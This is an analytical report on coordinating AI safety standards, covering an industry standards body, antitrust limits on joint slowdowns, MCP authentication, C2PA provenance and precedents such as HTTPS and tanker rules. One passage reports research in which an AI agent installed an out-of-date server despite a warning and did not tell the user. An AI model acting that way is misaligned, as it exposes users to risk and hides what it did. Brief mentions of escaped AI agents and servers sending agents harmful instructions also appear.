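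An industry body could make penalties more predictable. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Both reports describe a plan, and it is unclear whether the body has since begun work. The commitments of 3 December leave each company to hire its own auditor.

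FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its threats are serious because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. A Standards Authority for Frontier AI could copy FINRA's rulebook and inspections without any new law, but a company it expelled could go on selling its models unless the law required membership.

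The authority could still improve on the accord. For example, it could write one definition of compliance and assign each company an evaluator, so that no company picked its own. Members could also pay into a common fund and lose their money if they broke the rules, which would let the authority penalize them even if the law did not require membership.

### Why agreeing to slow down is legally different

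Rivals that meet to discuss safety also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to raise prices or restrict output as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most joint technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

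Suppose six developers agree that an outside auditor will test every new model for 30 days. Each can still build what it likes, set its own prices and compete on quality, and customers learn more about what they are buying. If the six instead agree to release only one new model each per year, customers get fewer models, however safe those models are. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that prosecutors or private plaintiffs could describe an agreement to slow development as restricting output or innovation.

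A safety motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between rivals under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would risk losing for the same reason.

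The boundary is less clear in practice than in these examples. A rule that no company may release a model until an auditor approves it is an agreement about tests, but it could slow every company down if auditors rarely gave approval. The companies would be in a stronger position if the delay lasted no longer than the test required and each company decided for itself what to do with the results.

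Existing exemptions help only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, joint production and the development of standards. Those who notify the government in advance are also liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses, rather than three times that amount. But the protection for developing standards covers the organisation that writes them, not the companies that take part, and a promise to do less research is hard to present as joint research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue regardless of its answer.

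According to Miller, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight suggests involving the government and possibly creating new legal protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Their suspicion of a general exemption is reasonable, since executives who may legally discuss when to release models could easily move on to prices. But the developers can do much of what they have promised without an exemption. They can let evaluators in, publish incident reports and agree on a test without limiting how much anyone produces. An exemption matters mainly for Amodei's limits on the rate of progress, and Congress could confine it to limits that a government agency had approved, for a fixed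 period, after meetings with a public record. The legal risk may also help to explain why the accord covers controls and audits but not speed, though the president's opposition to a slowdown is enough to explain the omission.

### Rules that suit large companies

Some critics see the project as an attempt to keep out competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators while asking governments to impose them on everyone else, a classic way to raise rivals' costs. A rule that hurts the company proposing it can still be profitable if it hurts competitors more.

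The cost of evaluation makes a joint standard plausible. Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of its revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The same programme would cost a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue twice that revenue. A start-up would need a smaller programme, but some expenses, such as a secure place to work and people who understand the models, do not shrink in proportion.

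According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Amodei has repeatedly said that lighter rules should apply to small companies that are not at the frontier. This would answer much of the objection if the threshold depended on what a model can do or how much it cost to train. A start-up that builds a booking assistant would then be exempt. One that trained a model as capable as Anthropic's would have to meet the same standard as Anthropic, and it should if the danger is the same.

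A joint slowdown can protect the lead of the developer that proposes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If every developer slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and its competitors lose their chance to overtake it. If the limits apply only above a certain capability level, the leader reaches them first and the others can catch up. Limits of the second kind are much harder to explain as a plan to protect Anthropic's lead, so it would be useful to check whether any draft includes them.

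Three of the largest developers are planning the standards body, and they could choose tests that their own models already pass. Giving small developers, customers and independent researchers seats on the body would make that harder, as would publishing the reasons for each rule.

### Developers outside the agreement

All six signers of the accord are American companies. A separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, has a wider reach in some respects. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten AI companies signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It is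 not yet clear how anyone will enforce the declaration.

Developers outside an agreement limit how much its members can delay without losing their lead. Suppose the outsiders are six months behind and keep advancing at the members' original pace. If the members slow their progress by a fifth, the outsiders draw level after two and a half years; if they halve it, after one year. In both cases the total delay is six months, equal to the members' original lead. Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. A delay that long would require a much longer lead or the outsiders' cooperation.

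The calculation is too pessimistic if outsiders depend on the leaders. A developer that copies published methods, or trains its model on a better model's answers, will also slow down when the leaders do. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten their position. Amodei wants to preserve that lead by restricting exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety, two aims that conflict. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

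Some safety practices do not depend on having a lead over rivals. Controls that stop a model from breaking into other companies' systems protect the developer as well as the public, so competition from another country is no reason to abandon them. Outsiders put the most pressure on practices that delay release or make the product less useful.

A joint standard is harder to apply to open-weight models than to foreign companies. Developers of these models publish the parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. They may be willing to join an agreement, since Mistral, which makes open-weight models, has signed the Paris call. Mistral can let outsiders test a model before publishing it, and it can shut down the copies on its own computers. But it cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, or stop them from removing the safeguards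 through further training. A joint standard for open-weight models therefore has to rely almost entirely on measures taken before release.

The White House has taken a small step towards cooperation with China by moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other that its own AI agents had escaped. But the hotline would not let either country check how the other trains its models, so it could not support an agreement to slow down.

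## Can a dominant AI standard be made safer instead of being replaced?

Developers who cannot agree on a new safety standard may be able to improve one they already share. A revision starts with the dominant standard's users, tools and reputation, which a rival would have to build up. But owners of old installations may never update them to the revised version.

### Who can choose each route

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for an industry to make its products work together. Companies can fight a standards war, negotiate, follow a dictator that imposes its choice, or use converters that translate between standards.

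| Path | Who can choose it | Use for a safer standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards war** | Any company able to launch a rival | Replaces the dominant standard | Can strand people who back the loser |
| **Negotiation** | Companies willing to bargain, usually in a standards organisation | Usually revises the dominant standard | Slow, and members can ignore the result |
| **Dictator** | A platform's owner, a very large customer or a government | Can revise or replace it | May choose badly, or in its own interest |
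| **Converter** | Anyone who can connect to both standards, unless an owner blocks it | Lets a safer rival coexist with it | May lose the safety feature in translation |

The company that controls a dominant standard can make it safer, but may not want to if the unsafe feature is profitable. A start-up that cares about safety can't revise that standard, though it can launch a rival. If the owner fears losing users to the rival, it has more reason to improve its own standard.

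Even a standard's owner cannot make a revision as strict as it likes, because companies may keep using the old version. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) studies forks, which are new versions of a standard that no longer work with the old one. In its model, a company sticks with the version it prefers if that version's private benefit exceeds the benefit of being compatible with everyone else. Suppose compatibility is worth 10 to a company. If, compatibility aside, the old version is worth 3 more to it than the revision, it will accept the revision. If the old version is worth 12 more, it will keep that version and perhaps persuade others to do the same.

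### How one protocol became dominant

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools and data. An AI app connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers a tool such as a calendar search. Without a shared protocol, connecting ten apps to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate integrations. With one, each app and each tool only has to support the protocol, so 110 implementations are enough. MCP therefore has a strong indirect network effect, because new tools make it more useful to apps and new apps make it more useful to toolmakers.

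Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and rivals including OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, according to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*. Farrell and Simcoe explain that an owner might give up control to reassure companies that build on its platform, because they worry that it will later change the rules to take their profits. A shared organisation makes that harder. Anthropic's rivals adopted MCP before the transfer, so this worry did not stop them, but the transfer gives them a reason to stay.

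The main MCP software kits had almost half a billion monthly downloads by July 2026, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of growth than of the number of users. In a survey by the software company Stacklok, nearly half of software companies used MCP in production and 19% used it broadly, according to Help Net Security's *Radware MCP Server Protection monitors agent activity and guards against protocol abuse* (2026).

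Adopters could still leave MCP. In March 2026, the AI search company Perplexity said it was abandoning MCP internally, and the internet company Cloudflare argued that MCP's design did not suit agents working at large scale. The July version no longer requires a server to track each session, which makes large services easier to run, and Cloudflare supported that version from the first day.

### Adding security afterwards

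MCP began as a way to connect an AI app to tools on the same computer, where a login seemed less necessary. As companies put servers on the internet, its maintainers added rules about who could use them. They based these rules on OAuth, a common login system in which a person approves limited access and the app receives a temporary digital pass, called a token, instead of a password. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes:

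| Version | Main change to the access rules |
|---|---|
| **November 2024** | No rules; each server's maker decides |
| **March 2025** | A framework based on OAuth |
| **June 2025** | Apps must specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain one meant for another service |
| **November 2025** | A new recommended way for apps to identify themselves |
| **July 2026** | Apps must check which login service has replied; the older way of identifying apps is due for removal |

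Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional, although some researchers describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers. A remote server that controls access should follow the OAuth rules, but one that lets everyone in also complies with the standard. Open access is dangerous if the server holds customer records, though it is sensible for a server that gives weather forecasts. A company can therefore install the newest version of MCP without becoming any safer in this respect.

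The July revision does give companies a selfish reason to upgrade, because its security changes came with the simpler design that many developers had requested. Farrell and Simcoe describe this kind of bundling as a way to spread a new standard. A server's owner who would never pay for better security alone may get some of it by upgrading for the simpler design.

### How many servers are protected

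*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records.

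*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July and found that 92% lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers protected by fixed keys, so it should be compared with Zhou and colleagues' 70%, not their 41%. In December, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. The samples differ, so security did not necessarily get worse between the spring and December. In all three counts, though, many servers remained open more than a year after the first OAuth rules.

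Servers that use OAuth may also fail to follow its rules properly. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers, and every one had at least one security flaw. All of these servers let new apps register automatically, so they may not represent the rest.

Hosting companies may be able to improve security faster than individual server owners. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compared servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts a login in front of the servers it runs, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the 56 Smithery servers was open to everyone, although connections to three of them failed. Seven of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere were open. The sample is small, and careful owners may be more likely to choose Smithery. Still, a host that requires a login by default can protect many servers without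 each owner having to act.

Defaults matter especially for new servers, whose owners have no old system to replace. New servers are common because servers come and go quickly. In Padilla's study, 42% of the servers found in one round had disappeared three days later.

Requiring a login on every server would show who is calling, but it wouldn't stop a trusted server from sending an agent harmful instructions. Servers can also change after people start trusting them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 370 had moved their internet address to a different host while keeping the same name. Many of these moves were probably innocent, but MCP doesn't alert people who have already installed a server when it moves.

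### Why old versions survive

Backward compatibility is the ability of a new version to work with products made for an older one. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an app states which version of the protocol it is using with each request. If the server does not support that version, it replies with a list of the versions it supports, and the app can try again with one they share, according to MCP's versioning guide. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also lets a server support both the July version and the older ones, which begin a connection differently.

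An owner who upgrades can keep serving old apps, which removes much of the risk of going first. But if new apps also continue to accept old servers, an owner loses nothing by never upgrading. In that case, as in the earlier model of critical mass, an owner who would gain 1 from upgrading but spend 2 on it stays with the old version even after everyone else has upgraded.

One-way compatibility works better. Suppose new servers accept old apps, but a share *s* of apps refuse old servers, and access to all apps is worth 10 to a server's owner. Upgrading then brings the owner 1 + 10*s* and costs 2, so it is worthwhile once *s* exceeds 10%. With the same numbers, an incompatible rival standard had a critical mass of 55%. The threshold is lower here because an owner who upgrades gains access to the apps that refuse old servers and keeps access to the rest.

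One popular AI app could therefore start the change by acting as a dictator and refusing servers that have not upgraded. But it would lose access to those servers, and some of its users might move to a less strict app. App makers could be in an assurance game, in which each would refuse unsafe servers if the others did. Apps would also have to require a login wherever a server handles private data, because refusing old versions does not keep out a new server that has no login.

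MCP's maintainers have started to retire old features. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that an earlier way of sending messages remained common after the maintainers advised against it, while its replacement had reached only 27.9% adoption. The maintainers had set no date for removing the old method. In *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (2026), Delimarsky reports that large companies using MCP called endless support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

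The maintainers now normally keep a feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal, or ninety days if they speed up the process. Delimarsky's draft allows the faster timetable for active security risks that nobody can fix in place. The draft also proposed that the old message method could go after three months, but the July release gave it a year. A longer period makes the revision easier to accept and keeps the old method in use longer.

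A feature removed from the written standard stays on the computers that already have it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on abandoned server programs that Anthropic had published as examples. The maintainers stopped supporting the programs in May 2025, but people and AI agents have downloaded them more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Some contain serious flaws that the maintainers do not plan to fix, although the researchers had seen no attacks exploiting these flaws.

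AI agents help keep abandoned servers in use. Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an agent suggested or installed one. In 98% of them, the server's name appeared to come from the agent's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the server. One agent saw a warning that a server was out of date, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

npm, the site that distributes the programs, also makes popular ones hard to remove. An owner can remove a program only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, among other conditions. One of the abandoned servers had 185,239. The rule protects people whose software depends on a program, but it also makes an unsafe program harder to remove as more people use it.

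### Recording where a picture came from

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds safety information to files that people already use. A camera or AI image generator attaches a record of how it made a picture, and editing software can add later changes to that record. A digital signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. Even an intact record cannot prove that a picture isn't misleading, since a camera can photograph a staged scene.

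C2PA, which attaches a record of a picture's origin and edits, is backward compatible because a program that doesn't support it can still display the picture. But the same program may discard the record when it saves a new copy, and the viewer won't notice that the record is missing. Suppose half of cameras create a record, 80% of editing programs preserve it and 30% of platforms show it. If these chances are independent, viewers see a record for only 12% of photographs. Adding it to every camera would raise this to 24%, while getting 90% of platforms to show it would raise it to 36%.

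Records also become more informative as more people use them. Suppose half of a set of disputed pictures are fake and no fake has a camera's record. If only 10% of the genuine pictures have one, a picture without a record has a 53% chance of being fake, so a missing record is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% of the genuine pictures have one, the chance is 91%.

Platforms often failed to label AI-made content in two tests published in October 2025. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, in the video's description. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several platforms, and only about 30% were correctly labeled. Indicator tested labels in general, so it did not measure how often C2PA itself failed.

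New laws in the European Union and California cover different parts of this chain:

| Date | Place | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 August 2026** | EU | Providers of new AI systems that generate content | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made |
| **2 August 2026** | California | Providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |
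| **2 December 2026** | EU | Providers of generators already on sale before August | Meet the EU marking rule |
| **1 January 2027** | California | Large online platforms | Show available information about a file's origin and do not knowingly remove it |
| **1 January 2028** | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and other recording devices | Let users include a record of origin |

The EU rule does not require C2PA, and California's rules for platforms refer to widely adopted standards in general. California's platform rules are the most useful complement to C2PA, because an attached record is useless if the platform removes it. None of these duties applies directly to ordinary editing software, which could still discard the record. An invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture itself, can survive when that happens, so using both is safer than relying on either alone.

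C2PA has an advantage over MCP when something goes wrong, because the certificates behind its signatures can be revoked. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one camera model after a photographer showed that the model could sign a picture taken with another camera. Software that checks certificates could then reject those signatures without anyone recalling the cameras. But the revocation also took away the proof attached to honest photographers' pictures.

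### When revision is the better route

A modest revision to a dominant standard can prevent more harm than a much safer rival if the revision reaches many more people. Suppose the dominant standard leads to 100 accidents a year. A rival that prevents 90% of accidents among its users, but wins only a tenth of all users, would prevent nine. A revision that prevents half of accidents and reaches 60% of users would prevent 30. The rival would need a third of all users to prevent as many.

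Revising a standard is most likely to work when one body controls it and wants to fix it. MCP's maintainers can publish a single set of rules, and the companies that make the main apps already follow their work. But control over the rules is much less useful without influence over the products. The maintainers can only tell a server's owner how a login should work, whereas Smithery can add one itself.

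A safety fix also spreads more easily if most users don't have to change anything. A new default at a few hosting companies can protect thousands of servers, while a fix that every owner must install will miss the careless ones, who may need it most. C2PA is harder to spread because it needs action from camera makers, software companies and platforms, even though people who look at pictures need to do very little.

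Finally, someone must be able to switch the old version off. If apps keep accepting it, the revision mainly protects people who were willing to upgrade anyway. Switching it off too soon could push users towards a fork or a rival, so the new version has to be easy to install before the old one disappears.

A rival standard is more attractive than a fix when the danger is part of the dominant standard's basic design, or when its owner profits from leaving the danger in place. The rival can start with customers who have strong reasons to care about safety, such as hospitals, and use a converter to connect them with everyone still on the dominant standard. The converter must reject any request that lacks the safeguards, or a hospital that paid for the safer standard will still be exposed to the old dangers.

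## How have safer standards displaced less safe ones in other fields?

Web browsers, ports and payment networks have each helped a safer standard spread by putting those who kept the less safe one at a disadvantage. They could do this because websites, ships and shops depended on them to reach customers. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is now spreading in a similar way. DNSSEC, a security standard for internet addresses, had nobody to enforce it this way and has spread slowly.

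### Encrypted web pages

When a browser loads a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone along the connection can read or change the page. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks the website's identity with a certificate, a digital document issued by an organisation that browsers trust.

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reports that HTTPS certificates cost between $20 and almost $1,000 in 2006. Fewer than 300,000 existed, although people had registered 40 million names under .com alone. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use HTTPS, but most other websites didn't follow. A newspaper, for example, had little reason to pay for a certificate when few of its readers would notice.

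Certificates became free in 2015, when the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically. Its five initial sponsors included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the certificate company IdenTrust, according to ISRG (2025), which runs the service. IdenTrust also vouched for the new certificates, so existing browsers accepted them. Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for other businesses, built the service into their products. This helped Let's Encrypt issue a million certificates a day by September 2018.

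Meanwhile, staying with HTTP became less attractive. Google gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in search results, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people not to enter passwords or card numbers on HTTP pages. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that most desktop browsing used HTTPS by February 2017, but half of the top websites still used HTTP by default.

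The share of page visits in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). In Firefox, the share rose from below 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years. Counting page visits can produce very different figures for people who visit the same sites. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people use Google's encrypted search page to visit the same nine unencrypted websites. One opens each site in a new tab, so only 10% of her page visits are encrypted. The other returns to Google before each new site, so 50% of his are encrypted.

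The measures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Some large websites had also switched after learning of widespread surveillance. Free certificates probably mattered most to small websites, which had the least money and expertise.

Browsers could introduce stronger warnings only as HTTPS spread. In 2015, a warning before every HTTP page would have interrupted more than half of all visits in Chrome, and people would probably have ignored the warnings or changed browsers. Chrome instead offered a stricter setting in 2022 and turned it on for everyone in October 2026. It now asks permission before opening an unencrypted public website for the first time. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

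The stricter setting was useful because HTTPS adoption had levelled off after 2020. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits and found that many could have switched fairly easily but had never given it much attention.

An AI app that plans to refuse tool servers without a login could likewise begin with warnings. Doing this for unsafe models would be much harder. A browser can check a certificate in a fraction of a second, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe. A website can also get a certificate for free, while making a model safer can cost its developer a great deal.

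### Oil tankers

After delivering oil, tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable. They pumped this oily water into the sea before loading again. A 1954 treaty limited these discharges, but it was hard to enforce. Someone had to catch a ship in the act, often far from land, and punishment was usually up to the country where the ship was registered. The UK government explains in an assessment of later rules that shipping companies do not bear the full environmental cost of pollution, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

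A new treaty, MARPOL, agreed in 1973 and revised in 1978, kept limits on discharges but also required equipment. Large new tankers needed separate tanks for seawater so that it never touched the oil. Many older tankers could instead install a system for washing their tanks with crude oil, which left less oil behind. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment, and the port could detain a ship that lacked it. Ports were to treat ships from countries outside the treaty no more favorably.

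In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the treaty's equipment rules could spread because each country that adopted them gave others more reason to do so. For example, suppose the equipment costs a shipowner $6 million and access to every port is worth $40 million over the ship's life. Installing it pays once the ports that would turn the ship away without it account for more than 15% of that value.

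Countries also find it easier to enforce the rules when others do. The first country to refuse unequipped tankers may lose trade to a neighbour's ports, but refusing them loses a country little trade once most tankers have the equipment. Enforcing the equipment rules therefore resembles an assurance game. The discharge limits were closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each country could enjoy cleaner seas while its own ships kept polluting.

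MARPOL also had a participation threshold, taking effect only after at least 15 countries, together holding at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, had joined. The first countries to join therefore did not have to apply the rules alone. In Barrett's analysis, a well-chosen threshold brings in enough countries to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

A high threshold can also delay a treaty, because the treaty cannot take effect until some of the more reluctant countries join. The oil rules came into force on 2 October 1983, according to the text published by Slov-Lex (2025), Slovakia's legal database. That was ten years after countries agreed the original treaty.

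In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that by 1991 more than nine in ten older tankers had separate seawater tanks, a tank-washing system or both, and nearly all tankers built after 1982 had both. Some owners might have installed the washing system anyway, because it recovered oil they could sell. The spread of separate seawater tanks is stronger evidence that the rules worked, because these tanks take up space that could hold cargo and save the owner no money.

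AI's closest equivalents to ports are cloud companies, app stores and large national markets, which could refuse models that lack a particular safeguard. A rule modelled on the tanker equipment might require a developer to give an independent evaluator access to its model, because access is easier to check than how often the model causes harm. But a developer can grant access and then ignore the evaluator's findings, whereas separate tanks keep oil and seawater apart whatever the crew does. People can also download an open-weight model without going through any of these companies.

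### Chip cards

American payment cards long relied on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a fake card. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, which makes the card much harder to counterfeit. This works only if the card has a chip and the shop has a terminal that can read it.

Before October 2015, the banks that issued cards absorbed most losses from counterfeit cards, according to Digital Transactions. A shop that bought a chip terminal would therefore mostly save the banks money. The major US payment networks then shifted the loss to whichever party had done less to adopt chips, according to the law firm Orrick (2015). Visa and Mastercard meant the change to encourage both banks and shops to upgrade (Chicago Fed, 2015).

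The rule gave banks a reason to issue chip cards before shops upgraded their terminals. If a criminal copied a chip card's stripe, a shop with a new terminal could prevent the fraud and a shop with an old one would now pay for it, so the bank would benefit in both cases.

Shops had more reason to upgrade their terminals as more cards had chips. Suppose a shop suffers $600 of counterfeit fraud a year and a new terminal costs $300 a year. If 40% of the fraud involves copies of chip cards, the shop is responsible for $240 and saves money by keeping its old terminal. At 70% it is responsible for $420, so the new terminal is worth buying.

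In September 2015, 392,000 US merchant locations accepted Visa chip cards. A year later, 36% of storefronts did (Visa, 2016). By June 2019, 3.7 million locations accepted them, or 80% of storefronts, and the number of Visa chip cards had risen from 159 million to 521 million (Visa, 2019). Petrol stations had until 2021 to switch because their pumps were expensive to replace.

Counterfeit fraud was also 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at shops that had upgraded, and 62% lower across all US shops. The overall rate of in-person card fraud fell by only 40%, partly because a chip alone does not stop a thief from using a stolen card. These figures leave out online purchases, where the chip gives no protection. Some criminals may have moved their fraud online.

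Payment networks had two advantages that would be hard to reproduce in AI. Their records showed whether the card and the terminal supported chips, so they could assign liability without a long investigation. Liability for AI harms is harder to assign because the developer, the business using the model and the person giving it instructions may all have contributed. The networks also had contracts with banks and shops that bound them to the rule, while someone harmed by an AI system may have no contract with anyone involved.

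### Post-quantum cryptography

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be too hard for both. It brings little visible benefit now, and both ends of a connection have to support it. Waiting is still dangerous, because attackers can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once they have a large quantum computer.

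Governments have responded with deadlines for post-quantum migration. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, moved the main US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). According to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*, agencies have until the end of 2031 to migrate digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program.

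Purchasing rules take effect sooner. New commercial products for US national security systems must support post-quantum cryptography from 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. A supplier that adds it for the government may well include it for other customers. Britain asks large organisations to plan their move by 2028 and complete it by 2035.

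Several organisations set faster timetables in the first days of December 2026:

| Date | Organisation | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **2 December** | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Owners of national security systems should speed up immediately |
| **3 December** | Cloudflare | It will finish its own migration in 2027 instead of 2029 |
| **By 4 December** | Google | Chrome will stop trusting one older type of key that certificate issuers use, from 15 March 2027 |
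| **5 December** | OpenAI and Anthropic | They will finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Other companies had started responding before this announcement because the two developers had already informed the US government. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had been briefed, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft also joined a public statement supporting the government's call. Cloudflare (2026) attributed its new deadline to AI-accelerated research.

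Chrome's deadline is the easiest to enforce. From March, Chrome will show a full-page warning if a website's certificate depends on the older type of key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. But the replacement certificate does not have to be post-quantum. Google expects fully post-quantum certificates to become available in early 2027.

Post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the traffic from people visiting sites through Cloudflare in October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Der Status-Quo des Post-Quanten-Internets 2025* (2025). By December 2026 it protected 73% of connections from people's browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. But only 18% of origin servers, the computers that store the websites, supported it.

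This gap probably exists because browsers update automatically and Cloudflare can turn on a feature for many websites at once, while each origin server has to be upgraded by its owner. The 73% also covers only data encryption. Checks of a website's identity still rely on older methods.

Early adopters also risk choosing a standard that later proves faulty. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the US post-quantum standards, though experts said it fell far short of breaking them. The NSA recommends designing systems so that their owners can easily replace one cryptographic method with another. Google recommends combining an older method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

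This migration had a large advantage over most proposals for safer AI because the replacement was ready. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so companies that wanted to switch quickly knew what to install. Rival companies could also support the change without losing customers to one another. An AI developer that finds its most capable model unsafe may have no replacement to offer and may lose customers while it looks for one.

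### Signed internet addresses

When a computer looks up a name such as example.com, the domain name system (DNS) returns the numerical address of the right server. An attacker who forges this reply can send the user to a fake website.

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS replies. The organisation at the top of the system vouches for the operator of .com, which vouches for the owner of example.com, who signs the site's address. DNSSEC protects users only if the owner has signed the address and either the user's software or the internet provider's checks the signature.

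Neither side gains much by going first. A website owner who signs an address protects only visitors whose software checks it, and software that checks signatures is of little use when few addresses have them. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (Lian, Rescorla and colleagues, 2013) showed that signing could also lose a website some visitors, because some faulty software could not connect to signed sites.

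In an invented example, signing would save an online shop $10,000 a year in losses from attacks if every customer's software checked signatures. If only 20% of customers' software does, the shop saves $2,000. If the shop earns $1 million a year and signing cuts off 0.3% of its customers, it loses $3,000. Signing therefore leaves the shop $1,000 a year worse off, before paying anyone to manage the signatures.

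By early 2017, more than 90% of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, used DNSSEC. Only about 1% of names under .com were signed with DNSSEC, compared with about half of those under .nl, the Dutch domain. The Dutch operator gave a discount for signed names, and some large companies that sell domain names signed their customers' names automatically. The technology was the same, so the low adoption under .com was probably due more to weak incentives than to a fault in the standard.

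HTTPS also made DNSSEC less urgent. If a forged DNS reply sends someone to a fake bank, the fake site will usually lack a valid certificate for the bank's name, and the browser will show a warning. DNSSEC might have replaced some of the organisations that issue certificates, but that required other new protocols. Hoffman's *Realities in DNSSEC Deployment* explains that those protocols languished because DNSSEC itself had languished.

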